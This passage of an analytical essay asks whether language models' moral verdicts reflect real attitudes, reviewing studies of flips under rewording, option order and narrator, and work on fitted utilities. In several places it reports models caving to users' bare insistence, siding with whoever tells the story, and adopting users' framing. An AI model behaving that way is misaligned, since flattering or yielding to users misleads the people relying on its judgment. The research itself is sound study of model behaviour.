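The other main source of the argument is an experiment on political and social opinions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.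 Most earlier studies that gave models the test instructed them to pick one of the listed answers.

When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, four of their ten models never picked a listed answer, and the most compliant model picked one for about three-quarters of the propositions. In 95 of 100 unusable replies they read, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion. They then tried increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 usually complied, while GPT-4 almost never did. If a model takes sides only under this kind of pressure, its choice is poor evidence of a view it already held.

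Next they worded the prompt's opening question in ten different ways for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, with the temperature at 0. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did on 14. Some changes of wording moved a model's overall position on the test's map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

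Finally, the models wrote blog posts and opinion pieces on the propositions after being told to take a clear side. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the majority answer changed from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in free text. It never changed in the opposite direction.

That one-way movement suggests that listed options pull the models towards agreeing, or that the writing task pulls them towards disagreeing, rather than that they answer at random. Across ten wordings, Mistral also did not contradict itself on 48 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did not on 39. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map throughout. In an earlier study that Röttger and colleagues review, GPT-3.5 stayed in that quarter when the researchers negated the propositions, but moved much closer to the centre. A real leaning combined with a habit of agreeing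 or disagreeing would produce this result.

Röttger and colleagues don't fully accept the third step. They suggest that the models fall somewhere between a single stable character and a mixture of many possible ones, with steady opinions on some propositions and answers that resemble random draws on others. They recommend making claims about particular settings rather than about what a model believes in general, and they write of values "manifested in" models to avoid saying that models have them.

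### Cancelling the format

A flip may reveal a fault in the question rather than anything about the model's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, answered "no" to almost all of Huang's yes/no questions, so anyone who saw only those answers would have thought it had no coherent view. But the stances Huang estimated from its numerical ratings differed from the average of all 23 configurations by only about 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1.

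Oh and Demberg's own data contain a similar case. The two versions of OLMo chose "Case 2" almost regardless of content. But when they did choose "Case 1" in dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, they saved the passengers 237 times out of 237 and 296 times out of 298. This leaning may not be moral, but it is a response to what the options described.

Averaging over different forms of a question doesn't create a stance where there is none. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, on topics such as sex and health insurance. In the original format, the models' answers depended heavily on which option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the answers of models without chat training were spread almost evenly. That is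 a reasonable result, since a model has no sex or health insurance. It also makes the moral results more informative, because the same kind of averaging could have produced an even spread there too, but didn't.

This reply explains flips caused by labels, order and answer words, but only in models whose stance researchers have recovered. It does not explain flips caused by retelling the story.

### Allowing for weak attitudes

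The first step is also too strong for hard cases, since a person who is torn over assisted suicide may lean one way today and the other next week. A more reasonable version is the weaker claim that a model with an attitude is less likely to flip than one without. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss arguments of this kind under the name "robustness strategy". If a student passes her tutor's arithmetic tests but fails everyone else's, the tutor has reason to doubt that the student understands arithmetic. On the paper's account, such failures should lower our confidence that the ability is there, by an amount that depends on how well we can explain the failures in other ways.

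This example applies the point to moral verdicts, using invented numbers. Suppose we think a model is as likely as not to have an attitude to a case. If it has none, its verdict would flip half the time when the question changes form, compared with 20% of the time on a hard case and 1% on a clear one if it has an attitude. The table shows how confident we should be, after a single test, that it has an attitude.

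| | The verdict flips | The verdict holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard case | 29% | 62% |
| Clear case | 2% | 66% |

A flipped verdict is close to decisive evidence that a model has no attitude when the case is clear, but much weaker evidence when the case is hard. Most of the instability that Scherrer and colleagues and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found was on hard cases.

This reply fails if defenders of the models call a case hard because the model flips on it, since no flip could then count against an attitude. The difficulty has to be established separately, for example by human judges, and the hard cases in MoralChoice never had that check. The reply also shows only that a wavering model could have a weak attitude, because a model with no view would waver too.

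### Steady values, uneven application

Perhaps the attitude is toward something more general than a single act. Two people can both value honesty and disagree about a white lie, and one person can apply the same value differently on different days. If models are like this, we should look for stability in their values and expect their verdicts to vary.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, on ten values such as achievement, tradition and self-direction. Individual answers varied from query to query, but each model's average settled in a particular region of value space. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a stable "value core" around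 which their answers fluctuate.

The averages may well be real, but they don't show that a model holds a value. An average of 150,000 answers will be steady even if each answer depends mostly on the wording. A habit of agreeing with survey statements could also move the average away from people's own answers. Part of the evidence that models return to fixed positions comes from a task that has little to do with values, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guessed which emoji belonged with a tweet and often repeated the same wrong guess. Better evidence of a general value would be an average from one set of cases that predicts the model's verdicts on new ones.

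In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) compared the principles that GPT, Mistral and Llama models state with the verdicts they give on scenarios from duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They report that a model that can state a principle may still violate it when the scenario is rephrased, with contradiction rates of up to 78%. Some departures from a principle are reasonable, because principles conflict and have exceptions. But if only the wording changed, an exception that applied to the first version should also apply to the second.

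*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two related findings. The first, "moral hypocrisy", is a gap between a model's abstract principles and its judgments of particular cases. People have this failing too, and we usually say that they hold the principle, though badly. The second, "moral mimicry", is a model's tendency to adapt its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Moral mimicry is a bigger problem for the reply, which assumes that the general value stays the same when the audience changes.

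### People shift too

If any change of verdict ruled out a moral attitude, few people would have moral attitudes, since their verdicts on hard cases change too. Shaw and colleagues start from situationism, the view in psychology that morally irrelevant circumstances shape moral judgment. On that view, it is false that a changed verdict rules out a moral attitude in people.

Grzankowski and colleagues make the same point about thinking in general. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah. Nobody infers from this that they can't understand questions. Early or small models made the same mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues also distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what the system does on a given occasion. Models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" do so mainly because they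 receive the word as a few fragments, without direct access to its letters.

The comparison with people weakens when models make errors that people don't. Röttger and colleagues write that models are clearly much more unstable than people, but they cite research on survey wording for the human side and didn't give people their ten versions. The evidence on typing errors is better. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports that misspelled words significantly shifted the survey answers of Llama 2 models on several sets of questions. In the 13-billion-parameter version, swapping letters within words had about a quarter of the effect of changing the order of the options. Oh and Demberg note that people are known to be robust to such misspellings.

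An error no person would make doesn't automatically rule out an attitude either. Grzankowski and colleagues ask how closely a system has to resemble people before we credit it with a mental state. An account of belief that requires discomfort at contrary evidence, of the kind people feel, may exclude models from the start, while one that requires only simple assertions may count basic chatbots as believers. The letter B could interfere with a model's answers as bad handwriting interferes with a human reader's. But anyone who claims this has to show that the model still has a view despite the interference, which again means recovering a stance.

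### What agreement between separate calls proves

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* makes the most direct argument that recovered stances reflect something lasting in the model. It argues that because Huang's separate requests for ratings "cannot coordinate", agreement across scales and wordings "must come from a stable underlying disposition".

This is correct, but it shows less than it seems to. A model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) assigns the same probabilities to the same prompt every time, apart from rounding. It therefore has many stable dispositions, such as always choosing B. The agreement between Huang's ratings also shows that the disposition responds to something the different forms have in common. They share the story and the choice it presents, so the ratings probably depend on what happens in the story, or at least on how the text describes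 it.

The disposition meets part of the definition of a standing evaluative attitude, because it exists before anyone asks and lasts until the company changes the model. (Huang's supplement documents a change in behaviour under an unchanged model name, so outsiders can't always tell when the model has changed.) It remains open whether the disposition is evaluative, meaning that it involves approving or disapproving of anything.

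An examiner who sets age ratings for films can rate violence consistently without objecting to it. She applies the board's guidelines to the content of each film, and would give the same rating whether the form offered numbers, letters or a blank line. She was disposed to give that rating before she saw the film. To find out whether she objects to violent films, we would look at what she recommends to friends, what she complains about and what she avoids.

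*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model's suitable answers to moral scenarios don't show the concern or evaluative capacities that normally lie behind moral judgment. It adds that people's moral decisions affect their own lives, unlike a model's. Grzankowski and colleagues are more permissive, and think we can often credit models with beliefs and desires because these may require much less than conscious experience does. They mention Daniel Dennett's view, which justifies attributing a mental state wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour.

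By Dennett's standard, a model's tendency to give certain ratings would begin to count as disapproval if it predicted what the model does elsewhere. Huang's free-text results are initial evidence of this, since the models' ratings largely matched what they wrote they would do. But the ratings and the free-text answers are both statements about the same familiar dilemmas, and Huang acknowledges that coherence doesn't establish moral competence.

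### The shifts that are hardest to explain away

Three kinds of instability remain hard to explain if a model's verdicts express attitudes. The first occurs when changing the order of the option labels changes the verdict on a case with a clear answer. In Oh and Demberg's controls, where one option killed nobody, Llama 3 8B chose correctly 97% of the time with the options labelled (A) and (B), and 48% of the time when (B) came before (A). Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 98% to 79%. No general value depends on which option is labelled (B), and people rarely make this mistake.

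The remaining defence is that the models knew the answer but reported it wrongly. Oh and Demberg suspect that the reversed labels were unfamiliar from training, and the larger model's accuracy stayed near 100% when they reversed "Case 1" and "Case 2" in the same way. A researcher could check by having the models write out the action they chose. If a model picked the wrong letter but wrote out the harmless action, its mistake was only in the label. Until someone does this, the smaller models' verdicts in that format are almost no evidence for or against an attitude.

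It is harder to blame the format when a model clears both parties to the same conflict. Indecision doesn't explain this well either, because the changes that Li, Menon and colleagues found were almost all towards leniency. A model that disapproves of an act should still disapprove when the other party tells the story, unless the two accounts differ enough to justify both verdicts. The model could also have a different kind of attitude, such as a settled preference for being supportive. Its "you did nothing wrong" would then express kindness towards the user rather than a view of what the user did.

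When a model changes its verdict because a user merely insists, the change is hard to reconcile with the model having an attitude, since the user has given it no reason to prefer the new verdict. A weak attitude explains some of this, because it takes little to move someone who is undecided. It doesn't explain why the models in Kim and Flanigan's tests often dropped even their most confident moral answers, unless that confidence reflected only a bias toward an answer letter. Models also vary enormously in how readily they give way. GPT-4o mini did so far more often than GPT-4o, and a user's bare opinion hardly moved Claude Opus 4.6, so this kind of instability counts heavily against some models having an attitude and barely at all against others.

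## Do steady verdicts show that there is one?

Steady verdicts can also be used to argue that a model has moral attitudes. On MoralChoice's clear cases, the better models chose the commonsense action whichever form the question took, each time in a fresh conversation. If the wording of the prompt had produced these verdicts, they should have varied with it. They didn't, so they must come from something that was there before the question was asked, which is most naturally called a moral attitude.

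An attitude should also show in many situations, and a list of obvious wrongs covers only a few. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices among hundreds of unrelated outcomes fit together like those of someone with settled preferences. Their results are the strongest evidence for the argument.

### Ranking 500 outcomes

The researchers collected 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, A or B. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking A would cancel out, and usually ran each prompt ten times.

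They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool that gives every outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², meaning how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. Suppose falling poverty has an average utility of 2, the kayak 1 and a gift of $10 zero, and each variance is 0.5. A model with these utilities would choose falling poverty over the kayak 84% of the time, and the kayak over the $10 also 84% of the time. The formula then predicts that it will choose falling poverty over the $10 about 98% of the time. If such predictions hold for pairs left out of the fitting, the choices behave as though they come from one ranking.

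The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. The largest models also had less than a 1% probability of circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The probability would be 25% if each choice were a coin toss.

The ranking also stayed largely the same when the form of the questions changed. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, replacing the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue, and inserting them into long logs of software work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But when outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid, the correlation depends mostly on the large gaps between them, so it can stay high even if the verdicts on close pairs flip.

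The familiar letter habits did appear when neither outcome was clearly better. GPT-4o tended to pick A in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have learned to pick a fixed letter to express indifference. But the better fit shows only that those letter choices carried no information about the outcomes. Averaging would improve the fit just as much if the letter were only a habit that models fall back on when the content gives them little to go on.

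Probes trained on the models' internal activations could also predict the utilities of outcomes, and did so better in larger models. When asked open questions instead of forced choices, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

So larger models do have something like a stable ranking, but it is less clear that the ranking is a set of values. Many of the 500 outcomes have little to do with morality, and preferring a kayak to $10 doesn't express moral approval. Coherence also comes easily to any system that scores outcomes on a single scale. If a program ranked outcomes by how favourably people write about them online, its choices would never be circular.

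The paper also found that larger models had more similar rankings, which fits this deflating explanation. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. But they argue that utilities have far more structure than ordinary biases and can guide decisions. The structure is real, but a good summary of what people prefer would have it too.

### Adding a neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

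Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the preference. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair among 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as before. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in 100% of comparisons. They conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

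GPT-4o may give neutral answers because it values the lives equally and leans one way only when it has to choose. Or its training may have taught it to say that nationality doesn't matter, regardless of any leaning it shows when it can't give a neutral answer. People would have a similar suspicion about someone who claimed to be impartial but picked the same side whenever they were forced to choose.

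The experiment can't distinguish between them, because it always set one life against one life. The ten-to-one figure concerns unequal numbers, where "No preference" is no longer the impartial answer, since anyone who values the lives equally should save ten Americans over one Japanese person. Offering that choice, with the neutral option, would have tested the claim directly.

The figure itself may also exaggerate the bias. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, in which the utility of saving *N* people is

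$$U(N) = a\ln(N) + b$$

Here *a* measures how much the model responds to numbers and *b* how much it favours the country. If two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by *d*, one life from the favoured country is worth *e*<sup>*d*/*a*</sup> lives from the other. With *d* at 0.23, the rate is about 1.3 lives to one if *a* is 1, and about ten to one if *a* is 0.1. A slight preference for one country can therefore produce an alarming exchange rate in a model that barely responds to the number of lives. Such weak concern for the number of lives would also be a serious moral fault, but a different one from despising Americans.

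Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved a model's average response by more than the typical difference between countries. Some of these questions are a poor test of a model's attitudes, such as one about how important religion is in your life, where a model has nothing to report. The researchers also didn't give people both versions, so the comparison with countries is little evidence of whether an individual's answers would move less.

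The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over forms of the question, while Khan and colleagues compared one form with another, and an average can be steady even if answers shift a lot between forms. The neutral option is a more serious problem, because every form Mazeika and colleagues averaged over was a forced choice. Averaging over letters, languages and wordings removes their effects, but it can't remove the effect of a feature that all the forms share.

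### Other things that hold steady

A person can give consistent verdicts without believing them. Someone who had memorised an etiquette guide could give its ruling on thank-you letters however the question was worded, and in any language they spoke, while thinking the rules absurd.

Training text is full of condemnations of clear wrongs such as murder, cheating and cruelty, so a model that learned only what people usually say would give steady verdicts on them.

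Earlier, we weighed a flip with invented numbers, assuming that a model without an attitude reverses its verdict half the time. On that assumption, ten steady verdicts in a row on clear cases raise our confidence that a model has an attitude from 50% to above 99%. But if a model without an attitude has learned the common verdict and reverses it only 1% of the time, as a model with one does, ten steady verdicts leave our confidence unchanged at 50%.

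Steady verdicts on hard cases are somewhat more informative, because the training text contains conflicting views on them. But chat training can teach a model a standard answer where the public has none. Scherrer and colleagues suspect this happened with the four models that agreed closely on hard cases.

A uniform habit of answering can also produce perfect consistency. Whether a test notices depends on what it varies.

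| Habit | Stays steady under | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option printed last | Rewording and repetition | Reversing the options |
| Clears whoever tells the story | Rewording, relabelling and reversed options | Telling the story from the other side |
| Calls every act wrong | Every equivalent form | Acts that are plainly acceptable |
| Answers "no preference" whenever it can | Every form that offers that answer | Ten lives against one |
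| Gives the verdict people usually give | Every equivalent form, on familiar cases | Cases that only look familiar |

A model with any of the last three habits would pass a test that only asks the same question in different ways, however many versions it included, because the fault lies in how the verdict relates to the case.

### Making a model more consistent

If steadiness were a sign of a moral attitude, a model that became steadier should also improve in other ways that an attitude would predict. One test of this is an experiment in which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a small Gemma 4 model for arguing well about dilemmas from novels.

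A logic program first confirmed that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties in any of the dilemmas. The model then argued each dilemma from five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. When it compared two of its own arguments, the result counted as a tie if its preference reversed when their order changed.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on hard MoralChoice cases that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
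| Quarrels in which the model sided with both parties | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Replies that avoided giving direct advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |

The model flipped less than half as often and became much more direct, using "must" and "should" more. But it sided with both parties to a quarrel almost as often as before, so its verdicts still depended on who told the story. It also accepted the assumptions in a user's question more often. The model scored its own replies on this measure, but the rate also rose, by 4.3 percentage points, when a larger Gemma model scored the same replies.

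De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that both changes arose because the reward favoured reaching a verdict, and the easiest premise to base a verdict on is the one the user has already supplied. They have not tested whether models accept the user's framing more often as they become more decisive during training.

Greater confidence alone could account for the drop in flips. Suppose that all flips were due to chance and that the model was equally confident in every case. It would contradict itself on about 15% of pairs if it gave its favoured verdict 92% of the time, and on about 6% if it gave that verdict 97% of the time. A five-point rise in confidence would more than halve the flip rate without changing which verdict the model favoured in any case.

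Putting four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced flips more than training did. It also lowered the share of quarrels in which the model sided with both parties to 26.8%, but the share of replies that accepted the user's framing rose to 29.0%. So a model can improve on some of these measures while getting worse on another.

The researchers tested one small model and ran each version of the training only once. But two variants of the training, one of which used invented dilemmas in place of the novels, reduced flips by about as much, and both resulting models sided with the narrator slightly more often than the main version did. The experiment shows that the flip rate can fall by half while the behaviour that an attitude should affect stays the same, but it doesn't show that the model lacks moral attitudes.

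### Acceptable verdicts and the reasons for them

The steady models may lack a connection between the verdict and the features of the case that justify it. This connection is central to *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), in which Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

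Suppose two models each recommend giving a kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life. One compared the years, and the other picked the patient listed first. They perform equally well on this case, but only the first responded to a reason, and its next recommendation is easier to predict. Haas and colleagues argue that competence, in the sense of responding to the relevant reasons, is therefore critical for predicting what a model will do and for deciding how far the public should trust it.

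UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, describes the tests proposed in the paper, based on an interview with one of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May. Models have probably seen the standard moral test questions and commentary on them in training, so evaluators need new questions that the familiar answers don't fit. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and confusing family relationships. A model that judged by resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest, whereas someone who weighed the reasons would ask whether it harmed or deceived anybody.

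The same scenario should also appear in different wordings and formats, as in the studies of flip rates. Evaluators would then vary its details, some morally relevant and others not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but not when the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model would change its verdict for the party but not for the day. Moral standards also differ between cultures, and better questions can't solve that problem, so the authors suggest that an international effort may have to develop separate tests for different cultures.

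*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes existing tests for relying on prepackaged scenarios and scoring only the verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) argues for testing reasoning quality, steerability and consistency instead of verdict accuracy. It includes consistency because a model that contradicts itself is unlikely to be reasoning well, though a consistent model may not be reasoning at all.

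Competence and attitude can still occur separately. The film examiner rates new films for exactly the reasons her guidelines recognise, whether or not she objects to violence. Someone else may sincerely disapprove of people with a certain accent, which is a real attitude based on an irrelevant feature. If a model passed the tests that Haas and colleagues propose, we could rule out the explanation that it matches cases to familiar text, but we still wouldn't know whether it approves or disapproves of anything. May does not think current systems have even moral competence, though he says that future ones might.

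### Evidence that would count for more

**Unfamiliar cases** are the easiest improvement to make. MoralChoice's clear cases are scenes that anyone could recognise. A better test would keep the scene but change the fact that decides the verdict. Suppose a driver accelerates towards a figure on a crossing, but the figure is a cardboard prop on a film set, and the truck behind would hit the driver if she braked. A model that condemns the driver has matched the story to a familiar one. If a model gave steady and sensible verdicts across many such cases, in many forms, it would be hard to attribute them to memorised opinions.

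**Revision for good reasons only** matters because an attitude that nothing could change would look just like a fixed answer. Testing for it requires distinguishing updating on a good argument from yielding to pressure, and the main gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison between good and bad arguments for the same conclusion. Asking a model to justify its verdict is a poor substitute. Tennant and colleagues point out that dilemmas often have several defensible answers, so a model can plausibly justify one verdict when it would as readily have defended another.

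How well a model's actions match its verdicts would be the most direct evidence of whether those verdicts express disapproval, since people who disapprove of something tend to avoid doing it. The results so far are modest. Mazeika and colleagues used open questions to make one of the few direct comparisons between models' rankings and their unprompted choices. Even the best models departed from their rankings in up to 40% of answers, and how impressive the matches are depends on the number of options, since guessing among five would succeed 20% of the time. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched its ranking only 36.6% of the time. Saying which painting one would save is also a statement, not an action, and the researchers describe their main method as measuring stated preferences.

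Khan and colleagues came a little closer to conduct with a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to convey opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and five models rated which letter they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions, and so did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. Some of the role effect is reasonable, because only the hiring manager's prompt mentioned an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to favour applicants who think about the long term. The study didn't ask the models for their views on these values, so it shows that their hiring choices are unsteady but not whether those choices match their stated values.

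Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78% between models' stated principles and their verdicts, but both are statements. A proper test would compare what a model says with what it does. In one conversation, the model would be asked whether it is wrong to hide a car's defect from a buyer. In another, it would act as a sales agent, with the defect in its files and no mention of morality. The agent would have to be free to choose, since a model under orders to sell the car may only be obeying. A match over many such pairs would be much better evidence of an attitude than any number of repeated verdicts.

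The remaining evidence would come from internal states that cause the verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues' probes show that a model's activations contain information about its preferences, but not that the model uses this information, as Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires. Testing that would mean altering the internal state and seeing whether the choices change.

Mazeika and colleagues did try another kind of intervention, training Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of its open answers that matched its ranking fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. This shows that training can change a model's forced choices, but it adjusted the model's weights in general and didn't target the states that the probes had found. The researchers leave editing those states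 directly to future work.
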